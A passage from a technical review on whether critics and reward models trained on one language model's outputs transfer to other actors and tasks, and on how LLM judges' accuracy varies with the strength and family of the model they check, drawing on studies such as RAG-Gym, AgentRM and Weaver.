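A critic can also learn an actor's style. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, call a critic on-policy if it was trained on the output of the actor it scores, and offline if it was trained on another actor's output. They compared two mathematics critics trained from the same Llama model on different actors' solutions.

| Actor behind the training data | Average tokens per solution | Average tokens per step |
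|---|---|---|
| A tuned Mistral 7B | 236.9 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 333.1 | 58.4 |

When the two critics guided the same actor with the same search budget, the actor wrote nearly twice as many tokens with the critic trained on the longer DeepSeekMath solutions as with the one trained on the Mistral solutions. In one example, the Mistral-trained critic gave high scores to short, wrong responses. Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest that the length of the training solutions caused the difference, although the two datasets probably differ in other ways too.

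In best-of-N, a style does no harm if all the candidates share it. If a new actor writes every query as a full sentence and the critic was trained on keyword queries, all ten scores may fall together without changing the order. But if the candidates differ in style, the critic may choose the query with the most familiar wording instead of the most useful one.

### Why the scoring head matters

How much wording affects a critic depends partly on how the critic computes its score. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two reward model designs, using the same language models, training pairs and loss for both. An explicit reward model has a separate scoring head, which turns the model's internal representation of a text into a number. An implicit reward model instead uses the same score as DPO, which is based on how much training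 has raised the model's probability of writing the response.

In a simple experiment, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked 100% of pairs correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing.

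An implicit model's score depends on the exact words. Suppose it learns to prefer a query that begins with "father". Training makes "father" more likely at that point, which can make equally suitable words, such as "dad", less likely. A query with the same meaning can then score lower than before. Likewise, lowering the score of the rejected response can raise the scores of its rewordings, which is how accuracy can fall below 50%.

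In an explicit model, by contrast, if the internal representations stay fixed, training on one pair changes the score of a new text in proportion to

h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the new text, the preferred text and the rejected text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a reworded version of the preferred query gains score along with it.

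The difference was smaller but still substantial in most tests on realistic data. These are average accuracies for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat responses, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New solutions from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
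| Mathematics | Mathematics from another set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did better than implicit ones when the wording changed, but not when the subject changed. Implicit models trained on chat scored 10 points higher on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

A new actor answering the same kind of question mostly changes the wording, so a critic that outputs its score directly from a separate head, like RAG-Gym's, should transfer better than a model that scores queries using its own probabilities. A DPO-tuned actor could score another actor's queries the second way, but the results from Razin and colleagues suggest that it would be a poor substitute for the critic. They tested only complete responses, however, and a search query is much shorter, so a single changed word may matter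 more.

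## What happened when critics were moved between models?

Most critics that researchers moved to a new actor improved its performance. A critic trained on the steps of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model even helped a 70-billion-parameter one. But the gains varied widely between tasks, and some mathematics critics did worse than a simple majority vote. It is also hard to tell what limits transfer, because many experiments change some combination of the actor's model family, its strength and the task at once.

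### From Llama to GPT-4o-mini

Xiong and colleagues used the critic they had trained on Llama-3.1-8B's proposed actions, without retraining it, to choose actions for GPT-4o-mini. The agent design was ReSearch. *RAG-Gym* reports gains on all four test sets:

| Test set | Without critic | With critic | Gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | 56.62 | 59.44 | 2.82 | 1.2 |
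| 2WikiMultihopQA (F1) | 50.38 | 58.00 | 7.62 | 3.1 |
| Bamboogle (F1) | 60.51 | 65.67 | 5.16 | 0.4 |
| MedQA (accuracy) | 76.75 | 78.08 | 1.33 | 0.8 |

The last column is this report's own calculation from exact matches, or from accuracy for MedQA. The calculation treats the two runs as independent and assumes 1,000 test questions each for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which is consistent with their scores.

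The MedQA gain is 17 questions out of 1,273, or about 1.3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. A paired test could be more sensitive because both agents answered the same questions, but the gain would be significant only if the agents' results differed on about 75 questions or fewer. On Bamboogle, the critic added only three exact matches.

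Pooling the four sets gives stronger evidence. The critic added 116 correct answers over about 3,400 questions, a gain of three standard errors. But 69 of those answers came from 2WikiMultihopQA, and the gain on the other three sets together is only 1.5 standard errors. The critic probably helps GPT-4o-mini with some multi-hop questions, but its value on medical questions is unproven.

The critic helped GPT-4o-mini less than it helped Llama. It raised GPT-4o-mini's average over the four sets by 4.2 points, from 61.1 to 65.3, compared with 7.7 points for Llama using the same agent design. Llama with the critic averaged 62.4, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini without it. GPT-4o-mini may propose fewer bad queries, leaving less for the critic to correct, or the critic may be worse at ranking GPT-4o-mini's queries. Training a second critic on GPT-4o-mini's own steps would help to separate these explanations.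 If it did no better than the Llama-trained critic, then moving the critic to a different model would have lost little of the gain.

### What random choice would add

The runs with and without the critic also differ in how the actor proposes actions. GPT-4o-mini proposes ten actions per step at temperature 1.0 when the critic is used, but one action at a lower temperature when it isn't. The gains in the table therefore combine the effects of the critic's choices and the more random sampling.

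A control that picks one of the ten actions at random would separate the effect of the critic's choice from the effect of sampling ten actions. The *RAG-Gym* project page reports this control for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. With Llama as the actor, random choice scored 2.0 points below a single action on MedQA, so comparing the critic's choice with a single action understated the critic's effect.

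If the sampling also lowers GPT-4o-mini's MedQA score by 2.0 points, random choice would score 74.8%, and the critic's choices would add 3.3 points instead of 1.3, or about two standard errors. But if GPT-4o-mini performs better at high temperatures and random choice scores 78%, the critic would have added almost nothing.

Random choice is still a weak baseline for a method that asks the actor for ten times as many proposals. Developers could use a similar number of model calls for ten complete runs and take the most common answer, which would be easy to count for multiple-choice questions like those in MedQA. However, this would also require about ten times as many searches.

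### Is a good search the same for every model?

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the critic can choose high-quality actions "in different LLMs" and serve as a plug-and-play module for models that users can't tune. That would follow if the quality of a search step didn't depend on the model taking it, but the experiment is too narrow to show that it doesn't.

GPT-4o-mini is the only new actor, and it comes from the same developer as GPT-4o, the judge that ranked the critic's training pairs. The two OpenAI models may favour similar queries, so an actor from a third developer would be a more independent test. The gains could also come mostly from rejecting obvious mistakes that both actors make, such as repeated or vague queries, even if the actors need different documents once their queries are sensible.

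Using the critic on new question sets did not appear to cause extra problems. It was trained on questions from HotpotQA and MedQA, yet GPT-4o-mini gained more on the other two sets. But those sets are similar to HotpotQA in form, so this is a much smaller change of task than moving to the open web. Even with Llama as the actor, the medical critic needed a lot of training data. When Xiong and colleagues trained it on 250 questions, the agent did slightly worse on MedQA than with no critic.

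### One critic for six actors

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, tested transfer on tasks in which an agent has to act in a simulated environment. They built their critic in three stages:

1. Llama-3-8B learned to imitate expert runs on three tasks: shopping on a website (Webshop), doing household chores in a text-based world (Alfworld) and carrying out science experiments (Sciworld).
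2. The tuned model explored further examples of these tasks with a tree search. Each state's value was the average result of the runs that continued from it.
3. The critic learned to predict these values.

These are rollout labels, so the critic learned how likely one particular Llama model was to succeed. In RAG-Gym, rollout labels produced a weaker critic than GPT-4o's rankings, perhaps because actors can answer from memory after useless searches. Memory is less of a problem in Alfworld, where an agent must find the right object and do something with it to finish a chore, so success after a step is better evidence there than in RAG-Gym that the step was useful.

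The critic then chose the best of five complete attempts by each of six actors. Three of the nine test tasks came from training, two of them in different versions. The other six were new and included text games and tasks that require software tools. Scores measure how much of a task the agent completed or, for some tasks, how often it succeeded.

| Actor | Main difference from Llama-3-8B | Without critic | With critic | Gain, training tasks | Gain, new tasks |
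|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 52.7 | 61.5 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| AgentGen | Same model, tuned on synthetic data | 38.6 | 44.4 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | Stronger | 62.4 | 74.9 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weaker | 36.7 | 43.5 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Much weaker | 16.3 | 19.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Another developer | 52.1 | 59.3 | 10.7 | 2.6 |

The scores with and without the critic give more weight to tasks with more examples. The last two columns are plain averages over tasks, calculated from the individual results.

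Comparing Qwen2.5-14B with Llama-3-8B best isolates the effect of a new model family, because the two scored almost the same without the critic. The critic added 7.2 points to Qwen's overall score and 8.8 to Llama's, which suggests that changing the family alone reduces the critic's benefit only slightly on average.

But that average includes a large drop on Toolquery, a task about retrieving information with software tools, where the critic lowered Qwen's score from 80.0 to 48.3. Toolquery resembles search more than most of the other tasks do. The same critic had raised Llama-3-8B's score on it from 76.1 to 82.1, so the task alone can't explain the drop. On the other five new tasks, Qwen gained 9.4 points on average, close to Llama's 10.4. The results don't show why Qwen's score fell on Toolquery. To find such a failure, a developer would have to test the critic with the new actor on each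 kind of task.

### Why stronger actors gained more

Within the Llama family, the overall gain rose with the actor's strength, from 2.9 points for the 1-billion-parameter model to 12.6 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization because a weak agent's experience helps a stronger one.

The larger gain doesn't mean that the critic judges the larger model's attempts more accurately. A critic can only choose among the attempts it receives, and a very weak actor rarely produces a good one. Suppose a task ends in either success or failure, and the five attempts are independent. The table shows the most that any critic could add:

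| Success rate of one attempt | Chance that at least one of five succeeds | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| 33% | 86% | 53 points |
| 60% | 99% | 39 points |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 10 points |

The possible gain is largest for an actor that succeeds about a third of the time, and it shrinks for weaker and stronger actors. A critic with the same accuracy could therefore help a stronger actor more in one experiment and less in another. This may partly explain why Llama-3-70B gained more than the smaller Llama model in AgentRM, while GPT-4o-mini gained less than Llama in RAG-Gym. Reporting each actor's results with a perfect choice would show how much of the possible gain each critic achieved.

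As in RAG-Gym, the comparison is between one attempt and a choice among several. There is some evidence that sampling alone doesn't explain Llama-3-8B's gain. When an untrained Llama model judged five attempts and chose one, the average was 52.1, slightly below the 52.7 for a single attempt. The other five actors have no such control, and some of the test sets are small. Every Maze score is a multiple of 4%, which suggests the set has only 25 problems, so Llama-3-70B's 20-point gain there would be five problems.

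### How much the actor's wording matters

The critic in AgentRM reads the actor's thoughts, its actions and its observations after earlier actions. When Xia and colleagues removed both the thoughts and observations, the average score with Llama-3-8B fell only from 61.5 to 58.3, still well above the score without a critic. The critic therefore gets most of its information from the actions.

Alfworld's fixed command format probably makes it easier to transfer a critic between actors. Actors may explain their plans differently, but they all have to issue commands such as "go to" followed by the name of a place. A search query can use any words, so a critic of search steps has to handle more variation between actors.

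Rewording the commands also had a limited effect on the agent guided by the critic. One test changed "clean [object] with [something]" to "clean [object] using [something]", and another changed "go to" to "move to". Across four such changes, the agent succeeded on 48.5% to 54.5% of Alfworld tasks, compared with 54.5% originally. The success rate of AgentGym, an agent whose actor had been trained on Alfworld, fell from 61.9% to between 29.1% and 49.2%. The actors may explain part of this difference, because the critic-guided agent's actor had not been tuned to the old commands.

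### Changing only the task

Xia and colleagues also kept the actor the same and changed the task. They trained one critic on each of the three training tasks and tested all three critics on every task. For comparison, they tuned the actor on one task at a time.

| What the researchers trained | Average change on the training task | Average change on the other two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The actor | +20.3 | −33.0 |
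| A critic | +10.2 | +4.1 |

Tuning the actor helped more than using a critic on the task used for training, but it badly damaged the actor's performance on other tasks, where critics usually helped a little. A critic doesn't change the actor's abilities, so at worst it chooses the worst of the actor's five attempts.

Some critics transferred to other tasks better than others. The critic trained on Webshop added 16.3 points on Sciworld, slightly more than the one trained on Sciworld. The critic trained on Alfworld did not help on either of the other tasks. Xia and colleagues suggest that its labels were less informative because Alfworld records only success or failure, while the other two tasks also give credit for partial progress.

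A bigger change of task removed the benefit almost entirely. When the critic trained on all three agent tasks chose among solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.1%. On competition mathematics it rose from 48.4% to 49.2%, and on programming problems from 13.3% to 13.9%. A random choice among five solutions would also leave accuracy roughly unchanged, so these results are not evidence that the critic can judge mathematics, although Xia and colleagues take the small effect as a sign that it has learned reasoning abilities that these tasks share. Math-Shepherd's mathematics critic also transferred poorly to the tool-use tests in ToolPRMBench, where it was right about as often as guessing.

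### The cost of a critic for each actor

Training a new critic for each actor would avoid most of these problems, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made separate training sets from the solutions of two mathematics actors, a tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Each actor wrote 15 solutions per problem, then 16 continuations from every step. For each actor, this produced about 1.5 million step labels, which implies roughly 24 million continuations.

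Their formula for the labels shows why scores from two such critics may not be comparable. If a share p of the continuations from a step succeed, the label is

r = (1/η) × ln(1 − p + p × e^η)

where η is a constant that sets how optimistic the label is. The idea is that training the actor will make successful continuations more common, so a step with a few successes deserves more credit than its current success rate suggests. The researchers set η to 2 for the Mistral data and 10 for the DeepSeekMath data. If one continuation in 16 succeeds, the step gets a label of 0.17 in the Mistral data and 0.72 in the DeepSeekMath data.

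The formula keeps the steps within a dataset in the same order by label, so it does no harm when a critic only ranks candidates. But a developer who switched from one critic to the other and kept a cut-off of 0.5 would start accepting steps that almost always fail. In best-of-N tests, critics trained on these labels beat earlier process reward models by about 1% on grade-school problems and 2% to 3% on harder ones.

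### Seven critics in mathematics

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues tested seven existing mathematics critics on actors from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The table shows how well the critics guided two of these actors on MATH500 as the number of samples grew.

| Critic | Model it was built on | Actors behind its training data | Guiding Llama-3.1-8B | Guiding Qwen2.5-7B |
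|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Mistral 7B | Tuned Mistral 7B | Poor | Poor |
| RLHFlow Mistral 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Tuned Mistral 7B | Poor | Poor |
| RLHFlow DeepSeek 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeekMath 7B | Poor | Poor |
| Skywork 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Tuned Llama 2, Qwen2-Math | Good | Poor |
| Skywork 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Tuned Llama 2, Qwen2-Math | Good | Good |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 72B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 72B | Qwen2-Math, Qwen2.5-Math | Good | Good |

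For Llama-3.1-8B, step-by-step search with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow critics did worse than a majority vote, which uses no critic. Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difference between the actors and the critics' training data, and conclude that process reward models generalize poorly across actors and tasks.

Critics did not consistently work best with models from their own family. Both RLHFlow critics were built on Llama-3.1-8B, yet they guided that model badly. Critics built on Qwen models and trained largely on Qwen solutions guided it well. Skywork 1.5B helped the Llama actor but not the Qwen one. Qwen models of this size are much better at these problems than Llama models, so their mistakes may be too subtle for such a small critic to catch.

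Some of the failures may reflect weak critics. Neither Math-Shepherd nor the RLHFlow critics guided either actor well, and the study doesn't test them on the actors that wrote their training solutions. If they also did badly there, transfer would not be the main problem. Critics that were better at finding errors in worked solutions also tended to guide actors better, which suggests that general quality matters. Liu, Gao and colleagues also cite evidence that a critic built on Qwen2.5-Math 7B and trained on human labels generalizes better than critics built on Mistral or Llama, so a critic's base model may matter as much as whose solutions it reads.

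A good critic can greatly help an actor from another model family. None of the critics had trained on solutions by Llama 3 models, so every test with a Llama 3 actor tested transfer. With a critic's guidance, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model beat an unguided 405-billion-parameter one on MATH500 and on problems from the 2024 AIME. The small model used many samples per problem, and the researchers chose the search method to suit the actor, the critic and the problem's difficulty.

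### When to let a transferred critic intervene

Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow critics usually worked better when choosing among complete solutions, while the Skywork and Qwen critics worked better when choosing at each step. Liu, Gao and colleagues explain that when a critic misjudges unfamiliar steps, choosing at each step can keep the actor on a poor line of reasoning, whereas the actor writes complete solutions without the critic's influence.

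The best way to use the critic also depended on the actor's strength. In tests with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, small actors did best when the critic chose each step, while large ones did best when it chose among complete solutions. For actors below 7 billion parameters, choosing step by step helped with hard problems, but choosing among complete solutions was better for easy ones. For the 72-billion-parameter actor, choosing among complete solutions was best at every level of difficulty.

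These results are another reason to test whether RAG-Gym's critic would help GPT-4o-mini more by choosing among complete searches, as AgentRM's critic chose among complete attempts.

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, differ even more from the actors whose solutions older critics were trained on. Park and colleagues tested one such model, R1-Qwen 7B, on MATH500. Its score rose 10.8 points when the Qwen critic chose among its solutions and fell 12.8 points when ReasonEval chose.

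### The experiments compared

The table compares each critic's gain on its original actor or task with its gain after the change. Baselines differ between studies, so gains are comparable only within a study. "Strength" includes changes from tuning.

| Study | Original → new | What changed | Baseline | Original gain | New gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RAG-Gym* | Llama-3.1-8B → GPT-4o-mini, four question sets | Family, strength | One action per step | 7.7 | 4.2 |
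| *RAG-Gym* | Llama-3.1-8B → its DPO-tuned version, HotpotQA | Strength | One action per step | 11.9 | 5.0 |
| Xia and colleagues | Llama-3-8B → Llama-3-70B | Strength | One attempt | 8.8 | 12.6 |
| Xia and colleagues | Llama-3-8B → AgentGen | Strength | One attempt | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Same critic | Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.2-3B | Strength | One attempt | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Same critic | Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.2-1B | Strength | One attempt | 8.8 | 2.9 |
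| Same critic | Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-14B | Family | One attempt | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| Xia and colleagues | One agent task → two others | Task | No critic | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral 7B or DeepSeekMath 7B → Llama-3.1-8B | Family, strength | Majority vote | Not tested | Negative with step-by-step search |
| Park and colleagues, Qwen critic | Qwen models → R1-Qwen 7B | Reasoning style | One attempt | Not compared | 10.8 |
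| Park and colleagues, ReasonEval | Other models → R1-Qwen 7B | Reasoning style, possibly family | One attempt | Not compared | −12.8 |

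## How does a judge's accuracy depend on which model it checks?

RAG-Gym's critic helped GPT-4o-mini about half as much as it helped the Llama model whose steps it was trained on. Two large studies of untrained judges found that a judge misses more mistakes when the model it checks is strong or when that model's solutions resemble the judge's own, which may explain the difference. Both studies tested judges on complete answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, not on search steps, so applying their findings to search agents is an inference.

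### Why strong actors' errors are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both actors and judges. Each actor answered each of 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks 64 times. The judges then accepted or rejected a sample of these answers without seeing the reference answers. Three of the researchers also worked on JETTS.

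Strong actors mostly fail on hard problems, which could make their errors difficult to spot. The comparison controlled for this by using only problems that every actor had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B as the judge rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. This share, the true negative rate, showed a similar decline for nearly every judge in all three subjects. Judges accepted most right answers from any actor, and slightly more from strong ones.

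Weaker actors make more surface errors. When GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, checked 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers, it found fewer of these errors in answers from stronger actors. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two numbers, each drawn from the first six primes, have an even sum. Its answer correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 100%. The judge rejected this answer.

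A strong actor's wrong answer more often comes from one early mistake, such as a missed case, followed by consistent reasoning. In a search, a judge can reject "Alexander Montgomerie" as the name of someone's grandmother without knowing anything about the family. But if an agent looks up the earl's mother instead of his father, it can reach Helenor Hay through a series of accurate documents, and the judge has to compare the first query with the question to find the mistake.

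Errors in the benchmarks may exaggerate the decline. If a problem's reference answer is wrong, a strong actor's correct answer counts as a mistake, and so does the judge's decision to accept it. But if the judge caught real errors equally often for both actors, such problems would have to make up three quarters of the set to lower the rate from 0.68 to 0.17.

### Why judges reject right answers to hard problems

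Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. Judges rejected correct answers more often on harder problems, but their ability to catch wrong answers did not change consistently with difficulty.

Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a right answer when their own is wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The probability that the bags end up the same is 1/3. A 3-billion-parameter model got this right, but the judge, GPT-4o, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

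When GPT-4o, acting as the judge, rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, GPT-4.1-mini found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution 39.1% of the time. The other rejections must have had different causes, unless GPT-4.1-mini missed some of the mistakes.

This tendency can make a judge less accurate than random guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the judge is confident in a wrong one. It rejects every right answer, and if the wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts half of them. Its balanced accuracy is 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges did score below 50% on the hardest language reasoning problems.

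### When is a stronger judge worth using?

Across all problems, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. On hard mathematics problems, though, the relationship levelled off. In one difficulty band, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both judged answers with a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o filter each actor's 64 answers and measured the accuracy of the ones it accepted. On 181 mathematics problems that the models solved 70% to 80% of the time, filtering narrowed the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5, closing 75.7% of it. Filtering helped less over whole subjects, where it mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong actor.

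The benefit was greatest for weak to medium actors. They produce enough right answers to choose from, and their mistakes are still easy to catch.

Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge added little on very easy problems, on very hard ones, or with strong actors. Neither judge helped much in these cases, with gains of at most about 10 points. A developer with a strong actor would therefore gain little from paying for a better judge.

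Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict still caught fewer errors from stronger actors, though the longer reasoning made the drop smaller. Qwen3-235B, a much larger judge, also caught fewer errors from stronger actors in mathematics.

### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine datasets. Their main measure is verifier gain:

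gain = precision − actor's accuracy

The gain is how much accuracy would improve if the actor kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. If the actor is right 60% of the time and 77% of the answers the judge accepts are right, the gain is 17 points. In tests of 144 actor-judge pairs, the gain predicted the actual improvement better when the actor had up to ten attempts than when it had three.

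If the actor's accuracy is a, precision is

a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR))

The table shows how a strong actor can reduce the gain. The 68% and 17% rates are those of Qwen2.5-72B, and the other inputs are invented.

| | Weak actor | Strong actor | Strong actor with easily caught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's accuracy | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Right answers accepted (TPR) | 85% | 97% | 97% |
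| Wrong answers rejected (TNR) | 68% | 17% | 68% |
| Precision | 64% | 82% | 92% |
| Gain | 24 points | 2 points | 12 points |

The strong actor has less room to improve, which would halve the gain even if its errors were easy to catch. Its errors are also subtler, which removes most of the remaining gain.

### Judging one's own family

Lu and colleagues found that, on average, judges gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking those of other models in the same family, and most from checking those of models in other families.

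Models that were better at solving problems were not better at checking their own answers. They accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer of the wrong answers from other families.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) finds that, on questions about medical images, every judge was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. This comparison adjusts for the dataset, how convincing the errors of the model that answered are, and how lenient the judge is. The adjustment for leniency is needed because a model may accept its own errors simply because it accepts most errors.

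Judges seem to accept more wrong answers partly because their own solutions resemble the actor's. Lu and colleagues turned each model's solutions into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how close the judge's were to the actor's. The closer they were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. When the two models came from different families, the gain from using the judge also fell as similarity rose. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the problem, because two strong models will write similar solutions when both are right, and strong actors leave less room for gains.

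The study also counts its "DeepSeek" models as a different family from Qwen, although they are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The averages may therefore understate the advantage of an unrelated judge.

Reasoning training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by 8.2 points on average and that of Qwen3 models by 35.4. After training, both groups gained less from checking their own answers and more from checking those of other model families, which widened the gap between the two gains. The gain from self-checking shrank partly because more accurate models have less room to improve, but the trained models also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers.

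Reasoning models may already do much of the checking while solving the problem, in which case a second check by the same model adds less. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Gains also varied by type of task. They were largest in mathematics and logic puzzles, and smaller on questions that depend on knowledge. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Search falls between the two. If a retrieved page names the earl's father, a judge can check the agent's claim by reading it. But a judge that has to rate a query before seeing any results cannot check it this way.

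### A different family helps, but a stronger actor hurts

The two studies are compatible. A judge from another model family will usually catch more of an actor's errors than the actor itself will, but errors become harder for any given judge to catch as the actor improves.

The fall from 0.68 to 0.17 combines the effects of actor strength and shared model family, because the judge and the stronger actor were both Qwen models, while the weaker actor was a Llama model. Shared family can't explain the whole pattern, since judges from other families also did worse with strong actors.

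*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of how the actor's strength affects the judge's accuracy. The judges were small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none of the seven actors came from those companies. The judges read each actor's reasoning and answer, then gave a verdict without reasoning first.

The table shows how many wrong answers the judges rejected. Each figure gives equal weight to the wrong answers they had accepted and those they had rejected when shown the answer alone. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

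| Actor | MATH500: accuracy | MATH500: wrong answers rejected | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 33% | 81% | 56% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 71% | 62% | 49% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 49% | 74% | 63% | 58% |
| Grok-4 | 79% | 62% | 72% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90% | 80% | 77% | 26% |
| Qwen3 | 98% | 9% | 71% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99% | 15% | 83% | 16% |

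Errors from stronger actors were usually harder to catch, even though no judge checked a model from its own family. Llama 4 Maverick in mathematics and Qwen3 on MMLU were among the exceptions. The very low mathematics figures for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 are unreliable, because each benchmark had only 200 questions and these actors got about four wrong. The MMLU results are based on many more errors, but 72% is a surprisingly low score for Grok-4, so some of its answers marked wrong may have been right.

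Zhu and colleagues also followed Tulu3.1-8B through its training. When preference tuning (DPO) raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 66% to 82%, the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected fell from 79% to 71%. Rewriting answers in a clearer or more formal style did not reliably help judges find the errors. For factual questions, it helped to have a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones. In a search, retrieved documents could provide similar outside evidence.

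### Tests with models from 2026

A judge from another model family still has to be capable. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Claude reviewed this material in a new session, and GPT-5.4 and two older Gemini models also reviewed it.

GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than Claude at finding the errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest reviewer. But Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage over two Claude reviews may come as much from GPT-5.4's ability as from using a different model.

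This study is small, and some records of Claude's reviews can't be verified. The errors were planted, so the study doesn't test whether Claude overlooks mistakes it makes naturally.

How often do judges from different developers make the same mistakes? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, a panel of k judges is worth about

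k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Majority voting was at best 0.2 points more accurate than the best single judge.

Judges' errors may be more independent when the judges check agents' work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 at checking whether agents' work meets written criteria. Their errors overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The equivalent figure for Kohli's judges is about 42%, if overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made. Kohli's figure could be higher partly because people often disagree about the sentences used, and models may all choose the same defensible minority answer and be marked wrong.

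### Combining weak verifiers

If judges make different mistakes, combining them should help. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, a method that combines verifiers and gives more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. Weaver estimates accuracy mainly from how often verifiers agree, so it needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions.

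Suppose each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and their errors are independent. If verifiers i and j have accuracies pᵢ and pⱼ, the rate at which they agree satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1) × (2pⱼ − 1)

Three verifiers give three such equations with three unknown accuracies. If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the accuracies of A, B and C must be 90%, 80% and 70%, assuming that all three do better than chance. If A accepts an answer that B and C reject, a majority vote would reject it, but the answer has a 49% chance of being right if half of all answers are right. Weaver uses a more general version that allows different error rates on right and wrong answers.

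These estimates depend on the assumption that the verifiers' errors are independent. If B and C share a bias and agree on 80% of answers instead of 62%, the same equations put A's accuracy at 75%, B's at 97% and C's at 82%, so A, the best verifier, appears to be the worst.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver chose one using 33 judges and reward models with up to 72 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions.

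| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten top reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9% |

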